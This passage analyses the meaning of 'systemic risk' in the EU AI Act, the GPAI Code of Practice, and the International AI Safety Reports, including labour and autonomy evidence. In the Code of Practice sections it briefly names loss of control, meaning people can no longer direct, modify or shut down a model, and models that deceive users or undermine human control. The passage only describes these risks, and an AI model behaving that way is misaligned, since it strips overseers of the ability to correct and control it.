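The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" can be read in at least three ways. On a narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if the most advanced models alone pose that kind of risk. On a comparative reading, weaker models may pose the same kind of risk, but the most advanced models must pose a higher level of it. On a broad reading, any large-scale risk counts if it comes from capabilities that an advanced model has, even if a weaker model poses it to the same degree.

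Suppose a new frontier model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and no earlier model could. This risk is systemic on every reading, provided it meets the rest of the definition. If the model also writes fraudulent emails that deceive three times as many people as older models' emails do, the comparative reading includes that risk because it is greater than before, but the narrow reading excludes it because it is not new in kind. If the model discriminates against some loan applicants exactly as much as older models do, only the broad reading covers the discrimination.

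The narrow reading is closest to ordinary language, in which a disease specific to horses is one that other animals do not get. It also explains why providers of weaker models have no comparable duties, since their models would not pose these risks. Oddly, though, a risk would drop out of the definition once weaker models could also pose it, just as more people gained access to the dangerous capability. The narrow reading also fits poorly with Recital 110, which lists discrimination and disinformation, problems that existed long before the most advanced models.

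The comparative reading has better support in the recital, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities and reach. This reading also leads to a workable test, because a provider can compare its new model with an older one on the same tasks. However, the definition has no phrase such as "greater in", and neither the Act nor its recitals explain how much greater the risk has to be, so it is unclear whether a model slightly better at fraud than its predecessor would qualify. The result also depends on which older model the provider chooses.

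The main evidence for the broad reading is that the recital's list is long and open-ended. The European Commission also described systemic risks broadly in an early set of answers, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. This reading gives the most protection, because a provider could not ignore a danger just because a competitor's weaker product already poses it. However, it gives the word "specific" little effect. It also requires one provider to address a harm that another can cause without having any duty under Article 55.

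The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists among the official guidance, mainly cover which models fall under the rules and which firms count as their providers. For these questions, the capability and training compute of the whole model matter. Once a model is in the category, its provider still has to decide which of its risks to assess, and the three readings of the definition lead to different answers. The Code of Practice reduces the practical difficulty by naming four risks that its signatories must always assess, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the definition.

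The comparative reading seems the most defensible of the three because it gives some effect to the word "specific", is consistent with the recital's statement that risk grows with capability, and does not release a provider from its obligations as soon as weaker models begin to catch up. However, it cannot account for everything on the recital's list, since bias does not necessarily grow with capability.

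Hacker and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They ask why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since many kinds of model can cause widespread disruption in these ways. None of the readings answers this objection. Even the broad reading adds to the risks that a covered provider must consider without changing which models the law covers.

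### Whether the Union market means the economy

The definition also requires a "significant impact on the Union market". As worded, this requirement applies whether the impact comes from a model's reach or from harm to health, rights or society. If "market" means the economy, harm to fundamental rights counts only when it also affects trade, prices, investment or something similar.

The economic reading takes the words literally. An impact on a market is normally an economic effect, and lawmakers could have written "impact in the Union" if they had meant only a place. Annex XIII offers some support, since it measures impact on the internal market partly by the number of business users. Hacker and colleagues criticise EU legislation for sometimes tying systemic risk to harms in economic market settings, which they consider too narrow.

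On the other reading, the Union market is the area in which companies supply their products, and the condition means roughly that the effects must matter in the EU. The Act uses the term this way elsewhere. Under the definitions published by the European Commission, a company makes a model available on the Union market when it supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The list of protected interests also supports this reading, because mentioning fundamental rights and society as a whole would be odd if only economic damage counted. Article 55 refers to systemic risks "at Union level" without mentioning the market. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the enforcement procedure, uses the same phrase.

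The economic and wider readings lead to the same result for most of the dangers people fear, such as a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, because these would harm the economy. The readings differ when a harm has little economic effect. If a foreign government used a frontier model to create thousands of convincing fake citizens and changed the result of an election without disrupting trade, this might not be a systemic risk under the economic reading. Recital 110 explicitly mentions negative effects on democratic processes, which makes the wider reading more plausible, but a provider that wanted to avoid assessing such a risk would still have an argument from the text.

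One proposal is to delete the market condition. The definition would then depend on the link to high-impact capabilities, the harm to the listed interests and the spread across the value chain. This would settle the dispute, but the condition contains the only requirement that the impact be "significant", and the reference to a model's reach is attached to it, so a simple deletion could remove both. Replacing "on the Union market" with "in the Union" would avoid these problems.

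### Closer to negligence than to finance?

Stout made a different criticism in March 2024, a week after the Parliament approved the Act. The Act's definition, Stout argues, has less in common with finance's cascading failures than with the Hand formula, a test for negligence from an American court case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* Under the formula, a person is negligent if

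*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a €1 million safety measure would prevent a 1% chance of a €500 million loss, the expected loss is €5 million, and it is negligent to do without the measure.

The comparison has some merit. The probability and severity in the Act's definition of risk correspond to *P* and *L*. Article 3(65) does not require one failure to cause another or many institutions to fail together. As Stout observes, very small harms could qualify if enough people suffered them.

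But the Hand formula poorly describes how a model comes to be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 51 classifies a model by comparing its capabilities or impact with those of the most advanced models, without considering the cost of precautions. Stout acknowledges that courts apply the formula to one party's conduct in a particular case, whereas the Act classifies models in advance. The formula fits Article 55 better, because a provider deciding how far to reduce a risk has to consider each safeguard's cost and effect. The Act's concept of systemic risk is also closer to the one in finance than Stout suggests. Its definition requires that harm can spread across the value chain, and Recital 110 mentions chain reactions, although the Act provides no way to measure either.

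### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher figure is the limit, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

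The implementing regulation of July 2026 lets the European Commission require access to a model's source code, its parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. This can include everything the provider's own employees can access, and more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can appoint outside experts after checking whether they have had contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous twelve months.

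A provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. In urgent cases the Commission can act sooner and temporarily keep a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. A dangerous capability alone would therefore not be enough if the provider had met all its duties.

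On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Those whose models have systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Mätzler had found the supervisors very cooperative before August, and takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models fall into the category and prepared their documents. The AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for firms that build products on a general-purpose model to complain about its provider.

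### Models used only inside a company

The break-in at Hugging Face raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. Andrš warns companies against assuming that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope.

The argument against applying the Act's rules to internal research models rests on two definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it to others for distribution or use in the EU. A research model that only the developer's own staff can use therefore seems to fall outside the rules.

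The argument that the Act covers models a company uses internally relies on Recital 97. Under the recital, a provider that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. However, the European Commission points out in its questions and answers that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

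The outcome may therefore depend on what the company does with the model. If a developer gives a frontier model to its engineers in Paris as a daily coding assistant, there is a strong case that the Act applies, because the model is part of a system in regular use in the EU. If researchers in California are still testing the same model, the research exception fits better and the link to the EU is weaker. Many cases will fall in between, especially when a company uses one model to help develop the next. A provider could also challenge the wider interpretation in court, because a recital cannot override the wording of the Act's articles.

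### Whether the threshold or the definition has changed

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed many parts of the Act but did not amend the systemic-risk provisions in Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII. Its changes to the definitions in Article 3 concern safety components and the size of companies. The threshold in the consolidated version is still 10^25 FLOP. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also generally supervises systems based on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and finance.

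The threshold is easier to change than the definition. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the figure or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the term extends automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it. The Commission has no such power over the definition in Article 3, so changing "specific to" or "Union market" would require a new law.

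## How the EU Code of Practice narrowed the definition to four risks

The definition in Article 3(65) is so broad that it gives a company little idea of what to test. The AI Act leaves that to a code of practice, which must identify the types and nature of systemic risks. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and close to 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, was published by the Commission on 10 July 2025 and covers systemic risk in a chapter on safety and security. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to show compliance.

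A company that signs the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, but it has wide discretion to decide whether it has found any. The main dispute during the drafting was whether the fixed list should include discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights.

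### The four parts of Appendix 1

Appendix 1 of the chapter starts with five types of risk taken from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any serious harm could count at this stage, since providers must draw on a long list of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health or the environment, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material.

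The second part narrows the range of risks by requiring three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The Code takes these conditions from Article 3(65) without explaining them, so the meaning of "specific to" and "Union market" remains unclear.

Six contributing characteristics also inform the decision:

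- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or may emerge only at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The chapter does not weight the six contributing characteristics or require a minimum number of them. An engineered pandemic could have all six. A slow decline in people's ability to work without AI would have only some, since it would be neither fast nor the work of a few people. Chain reactions, which are central to the financial meaning of systemic risk, are only one of the six.

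The first contributing characteristic on this list is hard to reconcile with the essential characteristics. If "specific to" is read narrowly, a systemic risk has to emerge at the frontier, and if it is read comparatively, the risk has to increase with capability. Either way, the first contributing characteristic would already be essential. Only the broad reading gives it a separate role, but the chairs publicly rejected that reading. The overlap may just be careless drafting, but it means the list doesn't help providers interpret "specific to".

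The third part of the appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors as sources of risk. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding faults in software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as deceiving users, and an affordance is something its setting makes possible, such as access to the internet. A model can be far more dangerous with internet access than without it, so a provider cannot judge the risk from capabilities alone.

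The four specified risks come last:

- *CBRN risks* come from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or obtain a weapon.
- *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence* covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation* is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

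These four risks count as systemic under the chapter, so the provider only has to assess how large each one is and whether it is acceptable.

### How a provider looks for a fifth risk

Measure 2.1 of the chapter requires every signatory to include the four specified risks among its systemic risks and to search for others. The provider lists risks its model could pose that might be systemic, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It must consider serious incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

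Suppose the model used by the forty banks recommends refusing loans more often when applicants write in a minority dialect. The provider would almost certainly have to include this risk in its initial list, because Appendix 1 gives discrimination as an example. The risk also meets two of the three essential characteristics fairly easily. Wrongly refused loans affect the market, even in the economic sense, and the bias spreads along the value chain from the developer to the software company, the banks and their customers.

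The discrimination may not be specific to high-impact capabilities. Appendix 1 lists "discriminatory bias" as a propensity, not a capability. Older models discriminate too, so on the comparative reading the provider has to test whether its new model discriminates more than they do.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025), by the civil liberties organisation CDT, cites research suggesting that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understand the dialect better. This makes it harder to dismiss bias as a flaw that will disappear as models improve. However, the finding concerns one American dialect, and a provider would need its own tests to know whether its model shows similar prejudice against European loan applicants.

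If the provider decides that the discrimination is systemic, it must develop scenarios of how the harm could occur, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and reduce it if it is unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Providers normally need independent evaluators as well. A provider therefore saves time and money by concluding that the risk is not systemic. The AI Office can question that conclusion because signatories must report to it on how they assessed their models.

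### What moved between the drafts

The fixed list became shorter with each draft until the third, and the wording on other risks changed every time.

| Risk | First draft (2024) | Second draft | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation | Always assessed | Always assessed | Always assessed | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Always assessed, as "loss of human oversight" | Always assessed | Always assessed |
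| Automated AI research | Always assessed | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Always assessed | Always assessed | For "potential consideration" | Must be considered |
| Privacy | Provider may add it | Must be considered | For "potential consideration" | Must be considered |
| Reliance on a few models | Not listed | Must be considered | Not listed | Not listed |

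The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) limited discrimination risk to large-scale, illegal cases that result from a model's propensities, and excluded intentional misuse. It gave the example of models being widely used in high-stakes automated decisions, which would include the forty banks. It also told signatories to consider "single points of failures" caused by reliance on a small number of models, the common exposure that worries financial supervisors. The final Code's appendix mentions critical infrastructure and economic security, but no longer mentions failures caused by this reliance.

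The biggest change came in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which followed 336 submissions on the second draft. The chairs moved discrimination from the fixed list to an appendix of other risks, which also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the stability of the financial system. Signatories still had to select a risk from the appendix if it was a reasonably foreseeable systemic risk and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, so critics were nearly, but not entirely, right to call these risks optional.

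The final text kept the list of four risks but strengthened the requirement to look for others. Every signatory must now consider the five types of risk, drawing on examples that include harms to fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a new source of risk. This lets a provider or regulator link discrimination to a model's capabilities. A company must therefore consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk from it.

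### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft angered several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission's vice-president that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement. They argued that the chairs had confused how a model is classified with which risks its provider must assess. On their reading, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in the systemic-risk category, and the provider of any model in that category must assess all the risks to the interests that the Act protects, including fundamental rights and democracy.

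*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) uses R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of the problem. Judging by DeepSeek's statements, R1 was below the compute threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it, for example because of its number of users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without having to address harmful bias. The final text only partly solves this, because a provider whose model is designated for its reach may still dismiss a harm that comes from that reach as not specific to high-impact capabilities.

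The chairs based their case mainly on the statute. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they gave the same reason for shortening the list. They said some of the risks they had considered were serious but better addressed by other laws, such as the EU's data protection and platform rules and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems.

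CDT replied that these other laws leave gaps. A product built on a frontier model may fall outside the high-risk category, and then the AI Act requires no assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Even if the product is high-risk, its maker only has to manage risks it can reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. If the bias is in the model, the software company that sells to the forty banks may be unable to remove it. The Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant technology firms, doesn't require such assessments. CDT also noted that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report such a breach without having had to assess the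 risk first.

Severity and measurability are also reasons to keep the list short. A bank can review an unfair loan decision and compensate the applicant, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. A developer can test before release whether its model helps with weapons, whereas discrimination in lending depends partly on each bank's data, instructions and staff. In the second draft, the chairs listed irreversibility and speed among their criteria, and also asked whether providers could meaningfully assess a risk and whether existing work had shown how.

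The chairs already had those criteria when they kept discrimination on the fixed list, so measurability cannot explain why they removed it one draft later. They did not cite measurability as the reason either. CDT (2024) had already asked for a more explicit and evidence-based weighing of probability and severity, which might have favoured harms that people already suffer. The model-sharing company Hugging Face also objected to the selected risks in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, and welcomed regular updates that would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns.

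Commercial pressure may have played a part. Several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant in a workshop on the Code argued for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. They see the downgrading of human rights as a sign that the process was giving way to corporate interests. The timing fits that interpretation, but it also fits the chairs' legal explanation.

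The chairs have a better argument from the wording of the Act than the negotiators' letter does. The letter, like the broad reading, gives the words "specific to" almost no effect on which risks are chosen. But the chairs' argument does not justify excluding discrimination in advance, because Recital 110 lists it and there is some evidence that it can grow with a model's size. Their claim that other laws deal with discrimination is even weaker, at least for bias that only the model's developer can correct.

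The final text is a reasonable compromise if providers take the search for other risks seriously. It also leaves them with some legal risk because, as Samwald and colleagues note, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If the Court of Justice adopted the broad reading, a signatory that had dismissed discrimination as not specific enough could be found to have broken Article 55.

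### Ambiguities that providers could exploit

A provider searching for other risks may interpret the Act's definition in its own favour. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 article on this danger by Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow with the group. Karathanasis criticises the definition for unclear and overlapping terms, such as "high-impact" capabilities and "significant impact" on the market. These terms leave room for disagreement about where a risk comes from and how far its effects must extend.

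Karathanasis assessed the risk categories in an earlier draft, which still included discrimination, against five factors: effects on the market, effects on society, effects on both, potential to spread, and dependence on context. Karathanasis also asked whether the categories would resolve the ambiguity or give providers new ways to use it. A provider could admit that a risk is significant but argue that it is not "systemic" under the Act or does not fit any of the Code's categories.

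The final text makes this harder for the four specified risks, because a signatory cannot argue that cyber offence, for example, isn't systemic. It remains possible for other risks. In the forty-banks case, the provider could say that older models discriminate as well. If the harm were damage to public debate instead of unfair lending, the provider could also say that it had no significant impact on the Union market. Karathanasis warns that companies have an incentive to behave this way, but does not report that any have done so.

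### Who signed, and what they assess

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The chairs expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have models with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter probably does not apply to many of the signatories.

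Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 if its model has systemic risk, and it cannot rely on the Code's four risks to settle which risks it must assess.

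The safety frameworks of two of the largest signatories stay close to the four risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which came before the final Code, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers CBRN, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Neither sets a risk threshold for discrimination or privacy, although companies can test for bias outside these frameworks. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a provider has since identified a fifth systemic risk, because the full documents go to the AI Office under confidentiality rules.

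The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a detailed study of another part of the chapter. It explains how a company should divide responsibility among its staff for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk, but leaves which risks count as systemic to Measure 2.1 and the provider's own judgement.

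## Systemic risk as harm from widespread use in the International AI Safety Reports

None of the four risks that the Code always treats as systemic is in the systemic category of the International AI Safety Reports. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups by how the harm arises. *Malicious use* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks, manipulation, or biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* occur when AI fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, including loss of control. *Systemic risks* come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and can arise without a malicious user or a faulty system.

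### Two wordings of the definition

The glossary of the 2026 report defines systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures, rather than directly from AI capabilities". Excluding risks that arise directly from capabilities makes this almost the reverse of the AI Act's definition, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A note in the entry points out the difference, but it quotes the Act only as far as "having a significant impact" and omits the conditions about the Union market and the value chain.

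In a footnote to their introduction, Bengio and colleagues instead describe systemic risks as the result of "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI". This wording excludes some harms that the glossary's definition covers. For example, if a single hospital reorganises its work around an AI tool and its doctors lose skills, the harm fits only the glossary's definition, because the use isn't widespread. If millions of people become emotionally dependent on an app built on an old, cheap model, the harm fits both definitions only if the model counts as highly capable. Otherwise, it fits just the glossary's.

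### From six topics to two

The interim report of May 2024, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), listed six systemic risks but did not define the term in its glossary. The six were disruption of the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration with its single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy, and copyright infringement. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), kept all six and defined systemic risks as "broader societal risks" that go beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems.

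The second full report, of February 2026, has only two chapters on systemic risks, one on the labour market and one on human autonomy, which was not among the original six. Bengio and colleagues explain that, after consultation, they narrowed their scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and for which the evidence is most uncertain. They wanted to complement assessments of AI's broader effects, such as the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI. They list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics they left out.

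The report's new scope does not perfectly fit the glossary's definition, because the report covers risks from the frontier of capabilities, while systemic risks, as the glossary defines them, do not arise directly from capabilities. The two are compatible if capabilities contribute indirectly. For example, employers are more likely to replace staff with an AI system that does the job well, so better models can disrupt the labour market even though the disruption depends on employers' decisions. The connection is weaker for risks to autonomy, because a companion app does not need a frontier model to make a lonely user dependent on it.

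### The financial meaning in the 2024 report

In the section on market concentration, Bengio also used the term much as a bank supervisor would, to describe a common exposure. If finance, cybersecurity and defence all adopt the same few models, a single flaw could cause failures in all three at once. The examples included an attack that overloads a popular AI service and disrupts the public infrastructure that relies on it, and a group of banks that use the same model, make similar choices and destabilise markets.

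"Systemic risk" was therefore both the heading for six topics and the name of a mechanism within one of them. Copyright infringement was a systemic risk only because it came under that heading. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* repeated the warning about simultaneous failures and gave "single point of failure" its own glossary entry. The 2026 report dropped the section, which made the category more uniform but removed the topic for which financial regulators have the most relevant experience.

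### Evidence on work

Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025, so their findings describe an early stage of adoption. They cite an estimate that six in ten jobs in advanced economies, and four in ten in emerging economies, are highly exposed to general-purpose AI, meaning AI can perform or assist with tasks in those jobs. Exposure does not necessarily lead to job loss. For example, a loan officer whose software summarises applications has an exposed job, whether the bank then dismisses staff or makes more loans.

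The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. In most experiments in real workplaces, AI increased productivity by 15% to 30%. The effect on employment depends on demand. If ten people each become 25% more productive, eight can do the work that previously took ten. All ten keep their jobs if customers want 25% more of what they produce, but two are no longer needed if demand stays the same.

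Two national studies, one in Denmark and one in the United States, found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. Studies of particular groups did find effects:

- Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online labour platform had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.
- Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.
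- In exposed American occupations, employment fell for younger workers after ChatGPT's release but held steady or rose for older workers.
- British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

These results are compatible with the national studies, because total employment can stay flat while beginners lose jobs and others gain them. It is less certain that AI caused the losses. Most of the research measures exposure to AI rather than actual use, since few countries collect data on which occupations have adopted it. If employers cut junior hiring in the same occupations for another reason, the figures could look much the same.

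Economists also disagree about AI's future effects on work. In 2024, Bengio described scenarios of a dramatic fall in the demand for labour as relatively fringe among economists. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the disagreement without calling these scenarios fringe. They traced much of it to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually perform nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. If AI does not reach that point, earlier automation is a reasonable guide to its effects. Workers displaced by earlier automation often suffered considerable hardship, but many workers' real wages later rose strongly, and more than 60% of employment in 2018 was in jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940.

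### Evidence on autonomy

Bengio and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It requires competence, including the ability to understand a situation and plan a response. Much of their evidence is about people losing these abilities when they hand over mental work to a machine.

In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after their workplace had introduced AI support. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed to the drop. A survey of 666 people found a strong association between heavy use of AI tools and low scores for critical thinking. However, the participants assessed their own thinking, and people who dislike working through problems may use AI more.

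A randomised experiment with 2,784 participants tested *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. This is directly relevant to the forty banks, where a loan officer may have to write a justification to overrule the model but can accept its recommendation with one click.

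AI can also influence what people want and believe. In another experiment, a chatbot that helped people write changed both the opinions in their texts and the opinions they held. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users. That would be about one million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, the number that Bengio and colleagues appear to use in a similar calculation. OpenAI also found signs consistent with psychosis or mania in about 0.07%, or some 490,000 people. The chatbot may not have caused these problems, and there is some evidence that people who are already vulnerable use AI more heavily.

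Some studies of *AI companions*, chatbots designed for emotional or intimate conversation, link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and one finds no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

All of this evidence concerns individuals. It doesn't show whether their difficulties could together cause institutions to fail. Bengio and colleagues mention that people with weaker judgement might supervise AI poorly in critical sectors, and that many small losses of autonomy could accumulate until society crosses some threshold. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods for measuring their combined effects.

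### Harm without misuse or malfunction

A separate category is useful mainly because serious harm can follow even when every model works as intended and nobody misuses it. Suppose each of the forty banks used to train ten loan officers a year. The shared AI product does the trainees' work more cheaply, so the banks stop hiring them. Its recommendations are good, and customers get faster answers. Over the next twenty years the experienced officers retire, and nobody has learned enough to replace them. When lending conditions change and the model's advice needs to be questioned, the banks have no one with the experience to do it.

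Testing the model before release would not reveal this problem, because the model has no fault, and punishing misuse would not help either. The shortage arises because all forty banks make the same sensible decision to stop training. If only one had stopped, it could have recruited from the other thirty-nine. A single bank would find it hard to prevent the shortage, because it would pay for the training while its competitors saved the money and later hired its best officers.

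Evidence on junior hiring, automation bias and doctors' skills gives some support to several steps in this example. But the studies cover the steps separately, and the sequence could stop at any point. For instance, a shortage of experienced officers would raise their pay, which might lead banks to resume training before the last of these officers retired.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this kind of reasoning much further. Its subtitle refers to "systemic existential risks", and the existential catastrophe it describes is a permanent loss of human influence over the future, possibly ending in extinction. The paper argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a sudden leap in capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

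The argument begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders care little about them. If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears. Deliberate influence also weakens, because a strike achieves little when machines can replace the strikers, and people without wages have little to spend.

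Competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that delegates them to faster and cheaper AI. Companies and individuals also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, so human abilities may decline before automation arrives. Economic and political systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs.

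Kulveit and colleagues describe two economic outcomes. In the milder one, people remain prosperous, perhaps through state payments or shares in companies, but have little say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and many can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is growing. Making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent either outcome, because a system that helps a company replace its staff as intended still contributes to the problem.

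Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy depends on people, noting that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Bengio, however, cited a fall of about six percentage points in labour's share worldwide between 1980 and 2022, with a similar pattern in the United States. This decline could mean that the economy was already becoming less dependent on workers before general-purpose AI. It also shows that labour's share can fall for decades without people losing control of their governments.

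The risk depends largely on whether AI will replace nearly all human work, which economists dispute, and just as much on whether people would respond while they still had votes and property. Democracies already support many children, pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, so economic usefulness is not the only thing that protects people. But the money for this support comes largely from people who work, and no state has yet had to manage without them.

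*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled for ten years, governments and workers would have more time to adapt than these scenarios allow.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Many actors contribute to this result and none intends it, so, according to the paper, much of the necessary risk management comes after development, in how society adopts AI and makes sure people's needs are met.

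Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, later joined the writing group for the 2026 international report. The interim report had already used the systemic category eight months before the paper appeared, so the category cannot have originated in the paper.

### Earlier research on risks to society

Researchers applied "systemic risk" to society as a whole long before they applied it to AI. The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) used the term for risks to "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport and telecommunications. It covered natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but excluded systemic risks to financial markets.

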